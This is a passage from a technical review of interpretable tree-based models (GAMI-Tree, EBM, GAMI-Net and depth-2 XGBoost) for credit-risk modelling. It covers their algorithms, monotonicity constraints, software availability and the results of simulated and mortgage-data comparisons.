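| Tree depth | 2 for continuous outcomes, 1 for yes-or-no outcomes | Keeps trees simpler where the pseudo-response is noisier |
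| Knots | 5, at the minimum, quartiles and maximum | Lets an interaction curve bend without chasing noise |
| Pairs per round | 10 | Keeps the shortlist short, since later rounds can add pairs |
| Rounds | Up to 5 | Lets the algorithm correct earlier stages |

The leaf regressions also have a ridge penalty, which shrinks their coefficients towards zero. The algorithm sets the strength of the penalty automatically, but Hu and colleagues found that the penalty was sometimes too weak, so they also capped the size of the coefficients.

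### Why the stages repeat

A round consists of the main-effect stage, the filter and the interaction stage, and each stage starts from the previous stage's model. The algorithm stops after five rounds, or earlier if neither stage adds a tree.

Hu and colleagues explain the need for repetition by analogy with two correlated predictors. Suppose $y = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Regressing $y$ on $a$ alone gives a coefficient of 1.5, because $a$ gets credit for the part of $b$ that moves with it. Regressing what is left on $b$ gives only 0.75. Stopping there leaves both coefficients wrong and the predictions worse than they need to be. Going back to each predictor in turn, and adding the new coefficient to the old one, corrects them:

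| Round | Coefficient on $a$ | Coefficient on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.984 |
| 5 | 1.002 | 0.999 |

Each round leaves a quarter of the previous error. At a correlation of 0.9, each round would leave 81%, so the error left after a fixed number of rounds depends on how strongly the effects overlap.

With only two variables and squared error, fitting main effects first does no harm, because the best additive fit gives exactly the main effects that hierarchical orthogonality requires. With a third variable, this order can distort the main effects. For example, if three normal variables all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, the interaction part of $x_1x_2$ has a correlation of about 0.1 with $x_3^2$. Fitting main effects before the interaction will therefore give $x_3$ a slight curve it should not have, and the errors from several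 such interactions can add up.

Hu and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation with 50,000 cases. The variable $x_{18}$ was not in the formula that generated the data, but it was correlated with variables that were. EBM and the first round of GAMI-Tree both gave it a false quadratic effect. In GAMI-Tree's second round, the main-effect stage produced the opposite curve, and the two cancelled. EBM had no later stage to correct the effect. GAMI-Net gets a similar correction from its final joint training.

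Repeating the filtering step also improves the choice of pairs. When variables are correlated, a pair that doesn't interact can score well because it resembles a real interaction between other variables. Lou and colleagues showed that boosting quickly reduces the weight of such a false pair once the real one is in the model, but the false pair still takes a place on the shortlist. GAMI-Tree filters again after it has fitted the strong interactions. The false pairs that resemble them no longer explain much at that point, so a weaker real interaction can rank higher.

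### Computing cost

Model-based trees are normally slow because the algorithm has to fit a regression on each side of every possible split. Hu and colleagues avoid most of this work by storing sums. A least-squares fit needs only two matrices, $X^TX$ and $X^Tz$, where $X$ holds the regression variables and $z$ holds the values being fitted. Both matrices are sums over cases, so the algorithm sorts the splitting variable into bins and computes them once for each bin. Any leaf is a group of bins, so the algorithm can add up the matrices for those bins instead of returning to millions of rows.

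The predictors do not change from one tree to the next, so the algorithm keeps $X^TX$ and updates only $X^Tz$. This reuse is exact for squared error because all the weights are equal. With log loss, the weights change with the probabilities, so an exact weighted $X^TX$ would change too.

They timed a one-round fit with 50 variables, a yes-or-no outcome and the number of trees set to 100. It took 18 seconds on 100,000 rows, 36 to 44 seconds on a million, and 224 to 312 seconds on ten million, depending on whether they used 20 processor threads or 10. Filtering the pairs took 52 to 75 seconds of the largest run, though they found that a sample of a million rows was often enough for that step. They estimate that a typical model with a few hundred trees in each stage takes about ten minutes to fit on ten million rows. Later rounds usually add few trees, so they take little extra time.

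### Keeping effects monotone

When a lender requires monotonicity, the whole prediction must satisfy it. Suppose the predicted chance of default should not rise as a borrower's credit history gets longer. If the curve for credit history falls by 0.1 over some range but an interaction surface rises by 0.3 there for certain borrowers, their predicted risk goes up. This is hard to prevent when an algorithm fits curves and surfaces in separate stages, and Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, decided against adding the constraint to EBM or GAMI-Tree.

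GAMI-Net's PyTorch version uses a penalty that discourages violations of monotonicity but doesn't rule them out. For a variable whose effect should increase, Hu and colleagues' 2023 overview gives the penalty as $\max\{-\partial g/\partial x_j,\, 0\}$, which is zero wherever the slope has the right sign. The monotone GAMI-Tree paper, from a few months later, mentions a GAMI-Net adaptation that uses TensorFlow Lattice, a library with strict constraints. A lender that needs guaranteed monotonicity would have to check which version it has.

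Monotone GAMI-Tree starts from XGBoost, which can already enforce monotonicity and restrict which variables appear together. The algorithm shortlists pairs with FAST or with interaction trees, then fits a monotone XGBoost model that allows interactions only within those pairs. The fitted model has too many trees to read directly, but the path to each leaf involves only one variable or one permitted pair, so the algorithm can add the leaf's value to the matching curve or surface. It then purifies the surfaces. Despite its name, the method uses piecewise-constant trees, like EBM's, rather than model-based trees. It also fits main effects and interactions together, which avoids the bias of a two-stage fit.

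XGBoost's documentation implied that overlapping pairs could allow a three-way interaction despite the restriction to pairs, so Hu and colleagues read the source code and ran experiments. They found that the documentation was wrong and the restriction holds.

Their guarantee covers the full prediction but not the separate curves. Purification preserves the sum, so the full model stays monotone, but a main effect can still bend slightly the wrong way. This comes only from numerical approximation when the variables are independent, but when they are correlated, even the exact main effect need not be monotone. A validator who sees a small dip in the credit-history curve therefore cannot conclude that the model breaks the rule and must check the whole prediction. The paper leaves open whether the main effect of a monotone variable should be monotone, and how purification could enforce it. It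 tests the method only on simulated data with four variables, where the true function was monotone.

InterpretML, the open-source library that includes EBM, has added two monotonicity options for it since 2022. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* dates an adjustment after fitting to May 2023 and constraints during training to March 2024. The library's developers recommend the adjustment because, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a constraint during training can push the forbidden pattern into a correlated variable, where it is harder to notice. The adjustment replaces a variable's curve with a monotone version but doesn't change its interaction surfaces, so the developers advise excluding every interaction that involves the variable if its whole effect must be monotone. A lender that follows this advice gives up interactions that monotone GAMI-Tree could keep.

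### Available software

Other changes to EBM have brought it closer to GAMI-Tree. Since its February 2024 release, InterpretML has by default smoothed the curves and mixed greedy steps, which pick the most useful term, into the original cycle. That release also added second derivatives to the ranking of pairs. Users can avoid the two-stage problem by listing main effects and interactions together so that the algorithm boosts them at the same time, but they have to name the pairs themselves. The Wells Fargo comparisons from 2022 and 2023 predate these defaults.

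InterpretML's *purify* function applies the table method of Lengerich and colleagues to an interaction. The developers moved it from a research folder into the library's public tools in June 2024. It is separate from the fitting function, so a validator who receives an EBM should ask whether anyone has purified it.

GAMI-Tree is harder to obtain than explainable boosting machines (EBMs) or GAMI-Net. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a free Python toolbox. The toolbox's user guide, SelfExplainML's *Interpretable Models*, covers EBM, GAMI-Net and XGBoost with trees of depth 2, but not GAMI-Tree. A bank outside Wells Fargo may therefore have to program the method from the published pseudocode.

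The depth-2 XGBoost model is a practical substitute. Each path through its trees uses at most two variables, and PiML includes a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues for turning the trees into main effects and interactions. The model does not need a shortlist of pairs, but with 50 variables it could produce up to 1,225 interaction surfaces, which someone would have to prune before a validator could read the model.

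## What the comparisons found

Hu and colleagues tested GAMI-Tree mainly on simulated data, where they knew the true function and could check the curves as well as the predictions. GAMI-Tree was far more accurate than EBM when the variables were correlated, and about as accurate as GAMI-Net unless GAMI-Net missed an interaction. On real mortgage data, all the methods scored almost the same.

### Simulations with a known function

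For the 2023 overview, Hu and colleagues used four functions with the same ten main effects: five straight lines, three parabolas and two hinges, which are flat below zero and rise above it. The functions differ in their interactions:

- Model 1 has the products of all 45 pairs of the ten variables.
- Model 2 has eight interactions of different shapes.
- Model 3 has four interactions, two of them built from sine waves that rise and fall several times.
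- Model 4 has six products of pairs and two three-way interactions, which a GAMI model cannot fully represent.

Each dataset has 30 variables. Ten are in the function, ten have no effect but can be correlated with the first ten, and ten are unrelated to the other twenty. The datasets have 50,000 or 500,000 rows and a correlation of 0 or 0.5. The outcome includes random noise with a variance of 0.25, so even the true function would have a mean squared test error of about 0.25. These are some of the average test errors over ten random splits of the data (GAMI-Tree appears in the overview as GAMI-Lin-T):

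| Function | Rows | Correlation | GAMI-Tree | GAMI-Net | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50,000 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.297 | 0.320 | 0.528 |
| Model 1 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.290 | 0.891 | 0.658 |
| Model 3 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 0.271 | 0.445 | 0.461 | 0.328 |
| Model 4 | 500,000 | 0 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.570 | 0.337 |
| Model 4 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.764 | 0.386 |

On Model 1, correlation nearly triples EBM's error but hardly affects GAMI-Tree's. Ten times as much data reduces EBM's error only to 0.690. In the 2022 version of this test, EBM's error was 0.604 even on its own training data, so its main problem was underfitting rather than overfitting.

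On Model 3, GAMI-Net and EBM both miss the two sine interactions. These have a combined variance of about 0.19, so a model without them can't do better than about 0.44. GAMI-Net's 0.445 is close to that limit, which suggests it fitted almost everything else correctly.

A similar calculation applies to Model 4. With uncorrelated variables, the part that only three-way terms can represent has a variance of about 0.3, so no GAMI model could score much below 0.55. All three GAMI models come close to that limit, and XGBoost beats them easily because it can fit three-way terms. With a correlation of 0.5, one- and two-variable terms can reproduce much of the three-way part, and GAMI-Tree and GAMI-Net outperform XGBoost. Hu and colleagues found this surprising, but expect XGBoost to win when the three-way part is large.

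They were also surprised by how badly XGBoost did on the first three functions, since it can also represent pairwise interactions. Overfitting is a likely reason. In the 2022 test of Model 1 with 50,000 rows and no correlation, XGBoost's training error was 0.170, below the noise variance. A GAMI model has fewer ways to fit noise, which helps when the true function has the GAMI form, as it does in three of these four cases.

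### Repetition and filtering

In the 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues also tested a version of GAMI-Tree that stops after one round of main effects, filtering and interactions. These are the test errors with 50,000 rows and a correlation of 0.5:

| Function | EBM | GAMI-Tree, one round | GAMI-Tree, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.900 | 0.609 | 0.317 |
| Model 2 | 0.419 | 0.346 | 0.274 |
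| Model 3 | 0.501 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| Model 4 | 1.030 | 0.788 | 0.384 |

Repetition halves the error on Model 1 by correcting main effects that the first round fitted without the interactions. Better filtering can't explain the gain, because the shortlist had room for all 45 pairs and every method found them. When the variables are uncorrelated, there is little to correct, and the versions with and without repetition score almost the same (0.287 and 0.288 on Model 1).

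On Model 3, GAMI-Tree achieves nearly all its improvement over EBM in the first round. FAST, the filter used in both EBM and GAMI-Net, misses both sine interactions, while GAMI-Tree's interaction trees find them immediately. On Model 2, the first round of filtering misses two of the eight interactions, and the second finds both.

One round of GAMI-Tree also beats EBM on Model 1, by 0.609 to 0.900. The test does not show how much of this advantage comes from the sloping pieces in the trees and how much from adding only the best tree at each step.

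The curves improve along with the predictions. On Model 4 with correlated variables, full GAMI-Tree and GAMI-Net stay close to the true shape. EBM and the one-round version both show an upward bend where the two hinges should be flat, so a validator reading the EBM curves would see an effect that doesn't exist.

### Mortgages and bike rentals

The mortgage test uses the million loan records described earlier. Its score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen troubled loan as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one. The bike-sharing test predicts the logarithm of hourly rentals from the date, time and weather, using about 17,000 records.

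| Test | XGBoost | GAMI-Tree | EBM | GAMI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage AUC (higher is better) | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.850 |
| Bike-sharing squared error (lower is better) | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.119 |

On the mortgage data, XGBoost's AUC is 0.005 higher than GAMI-Tree's, which means it ranks five more pairs of loans correctly in every thousand. The AUCs are averages over ten splits, with a standard deviation of 0.003 for each method. In the 2022 paper, which used a single split, GAMI-Tree was slightly ahead (0.858 against 0.857), so the mortgage results do not show which model is better.

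The methods differ more in the interactions they find than in their accuracy. GAMI-Tree's top four interactions include credit score with unemployment rate, and credit score with a marker for the period before the financial crisis. EBM has neither, and several of its top ten involve a flag for late delinquency, which applies to only 0.2% of the records. GAMI-Net also lacked the unemployment interaction until Hu and colleagues gave it a longer shortlist. A validator could therefore get quite different accounts of mortgage risk from models with nearly the same AUC.

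The bike-sharing scores come from one split of the data, and the gap between GAMI-Tree and EBM is small. The one-round version of GAMI-Tree scored 0.111, slightly worse than EBM, so GAMI-Tree's lead here depends on running more than one round.

### Reasons for caution

GAMI-Tree's developers designed and ran all of these tests. They took some care to be fair, tuning EBM over 12 random settings, leaving GAMI-Tree almost entirely at its defaults, and getting help with GAMI-Net from its lead author, Zebin Yang. But who runs a comparison can greatly affect the results. Burning Cost (2026), a site about insurance pricing, describes Doohan and colleagues' analysis of 143 papers, in which the paper a result came from explained 76–97% of the variance in performance ratios between models.

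Hu and colleagues also used their knowledge of the true functions to set the number of candidate pairs, at 45 for Model 1 and ten for the others. A bank would not know these numbers. The choice made the task easier for EBM, GAMI-Net and GAMI-Tree, but it probably helped GAMI-Tree least because GAMI-Tree can add pairs in later rounds.

The most serious limit for lenders is that the differences almost disappear when the outcome is yes or no, such as default. Hu and colleagues repeated all 16 simulations with such outcomes, and the test AUCs of GAMI-Tree and EBM never differed by more than 0.006. On Model 1 with 50,000 rows and a correlation of 0.5, EBM's squared error had been almost three times GAMI-Tree's, but the AUCs were 0.964 and 0.962. A yes-or-no outcome contains less information about the underlying function, so the methods are harder to distinguish. GAMI-Tree's curves were still somewhat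 more accurate, especially with 500,000 rows.

The scores also predate InterpretML's 2024 changes to EBM, so an error of 0.891 from 2023 says little about the current version.

GAMI-Tree seems to have had no independent test. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a comparison of five additive models, including EBM and GAMI-Net. The researchers chose models with publicly accessible code, which may explain why GAMI-Tree is not among them.

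### Depth-2 XGBoost as a competitor

In 2024, Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues showed that a depth-2 XGBoost model can be converted into curves and surfaces without approximation, which calls into question whether a bank needs a specialised algorithm at all.

The conversion starts from the leaves. A boosted model is a sum of leaf values, each of which applies only to cases within certain ranges:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_m v_m \prod_{j \in S_m} I(l_{mj} \le x_j < u_{mj}),$$

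where $v_m$ is the value of leaf $m$ after multiplying by the learning rate, $S_m$ is the set of variables on the path to it, and $I$ is 1 when $x_j$ lies between the limits $l_{mj}$ and $u_{mj}$ and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a tree splits credit scores at 660. Below 660, it splits on the loan-to-value ratio and adds 0.1 for ratios under 90% and 0.5 for the rest. Above 660, it splits the credit score again at 740 and subtracts 0.1 or 0.3. The two leaves above 660 depend only on the credit score, so their values go into the credit-score curve, while the two below 660 depend on both variables and go into the surface. After doing this for every tree, the algorithm purifies the surfaces.

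Yang and colleagues compared XGBoost models of different depths with EBM and GAMI-Net on four datasets. Their errors are root mean squared errors, while the earlier tables give mean squared errors. Their bike-sharing test also used fewer variables, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

| Data and measure | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | EBM | GAMI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
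| Friedman, error | 1.423 | 0.509 | 0.571 | 0.693 | 0.603 | 0.149 |
| Bike sharing, error | 0.662 | 0.413 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.439 |
| Simulated credit, AUC | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Taiwan credit cards, AUC | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.776 | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.770 |

The Friedman data come from a standard test function with five relevant variables and one interaction. This version has 2,000 rows and adds five irrelevant variables. Depth-2 XGBoost clearly beats EBM, which Yang and colleagues attribute to fitting main effects and interactions together instead of in stages. GAMI-Net is far better than both because the true function is smooth and they can only approximate it with steps. GAMI-Tree, which fits sloping pieces, might also do well here, but Yang and colleagues mention it only as related work and did not test it. On the other three datasets, depth-2 XGBoost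 and EBM are practically equal.

On the Friedman data, depth-2 XGBoost used all 45 pairs of variables, though only one pair has a real interaction. Yang and colleagues therefore added a pruning step, which first uses a penalized linear model to discard weak effects and then checks the rest by adding and removing them one at a time. On these data, the linear model could cut the list to five main effects and the one real interaction with little loss of fit, and pruning reduced the error to about 0.425. On the Taiwan credit card data, they also required the effects to be monotone. Pruning then cut the number of surfaces from 97 to 24, and the AUC stayed at about 0.772.

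For a credit model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, this is a strong alternative to GAMI-Tree, because the software is free and the published tests show no clear loss of accuracy. The case for GAMI-Tree is stronger when the outcome is continuous, the effects are smooth and the variables are correlated, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

### When pairwise interactions are too few

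The depth results also indicate how much performance a model loses when it is limited to pairwise interactions. On the bike-sharing data, going from depth 1 to depth 2 gives 93% of the improvement available up to depth 5. On both credit datasets, depths 2 to 5 differ by no more than 0.002 in AUC, well within the variation between runs. Even depth 1, which allows no interactions, comes within 0.004 of the best AUC on the Taiwan data.

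Other datasets do need higher-order terms. In *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, Park, Kong and Kim (2025) fitted a functional ANOVA model with no preset limit on interaction order. On Servo, a dataset of 167 cases, the model's error was 0.316, against 0.802 and 0.820 for two models limited to pairwise interactions. On Madelon, which has 500 variables, its AUC was 0.866, against 0.644 and 0.553, and its most important term was a three-way interaction. On customer churn, which is closer to a lender's problem, the AUCs were 0.852 for the unrestricted model and 0.848 for both restricted ones.

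Cheon, Joo and Lee give broader evidence in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026). Each step of their method, MJBoost, adds curves for several variables and passes the sum through another curve, which can produce interactions of any order. The fitted model still splits exactly into main effects, pairwise interactions and a higher-order remainder, although this split treats the variables as independent.

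On 35 regression tasks, MJBoost was significantly more accurate than EBM on 21 and less accurate on two. Main effects and pairwise interactions accounted for a median of 99.2% of the variance in MJBoost's predictions. Dropping the remainder raised the test error by a median of 4.1%, but on one task, predicting the frame rates of computer games, the error became about 20 times as large.

A small share of variance can matter this much because its effect depends on how accurate the full model is. Suppose the predictions have a variance of 1 and the higher-order part has a variance of 0.008, or a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the full model's typical error is 0.01, dropping that part raises the error to about 0.09, nine times as much. If the typical error is 0.9, dropping it raises the error by only about half a percent. Engineering data can resemble the first case, while default prediction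 is more like the second because much of what makes a borrower default is not in the loan file. On 32 binary classification tasks, Cheon and colleagues found that MJBoost and EBM performed about equally, with mean AUCs of 0.893 and 0.895.

A high share of variance is therefore weak evidence that pairwise interactions are enough. A bank can test this directly by comparing its GAMI model with an unrestricted one on new data.

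*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) questions whether surfaces are readable. The paper proposes a model that replaces them with several curves per variable, each for a different group of cases. In a bike-sharing model, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. The groups can depend on two conditions, such as working days in the second year, so the model can represent some three-way interactions that a GAMI model can't. But it is somewhat less accurate than EBM with pairs. Across 24 datasets, it did better on one, tied on 12 and did worse on 11.

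In a user study in the same paper, 25 people answered questions about how changing the hour would affect predicted rentals. They were right 54% of the time with the separate curves and 34% with a GAMI model's main effect and heat maps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert scored 65% and 31%. The study was small, and practice may explain part of the gap because the study did not balance the order in which people saw the two formats. Even so, it casts doubt on the assumption that models made of curves and heat maps are easy to read.

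In default prediction, the interactions may also be less reliable than the main effects. In a master's thesis at Lund University, *Functional ANOVA for Inherently Interpretable Gradient Boosting in PD Modelling*, Kopelman (2026) decomposed shallow boosted trees fitted to Polish bankruptcy data and found that the main effects were more stable and easier to interpret than the interactions. In simulations, the method recovered both kinds of effect well when the target function was observed directly. Recovery was weaker when the target was a hidden risk score, though the main effects were still approximately right. A bank that finds an unexpected interaction in a default model should therefore check that it reappears in other samples before using it to explain a decision.
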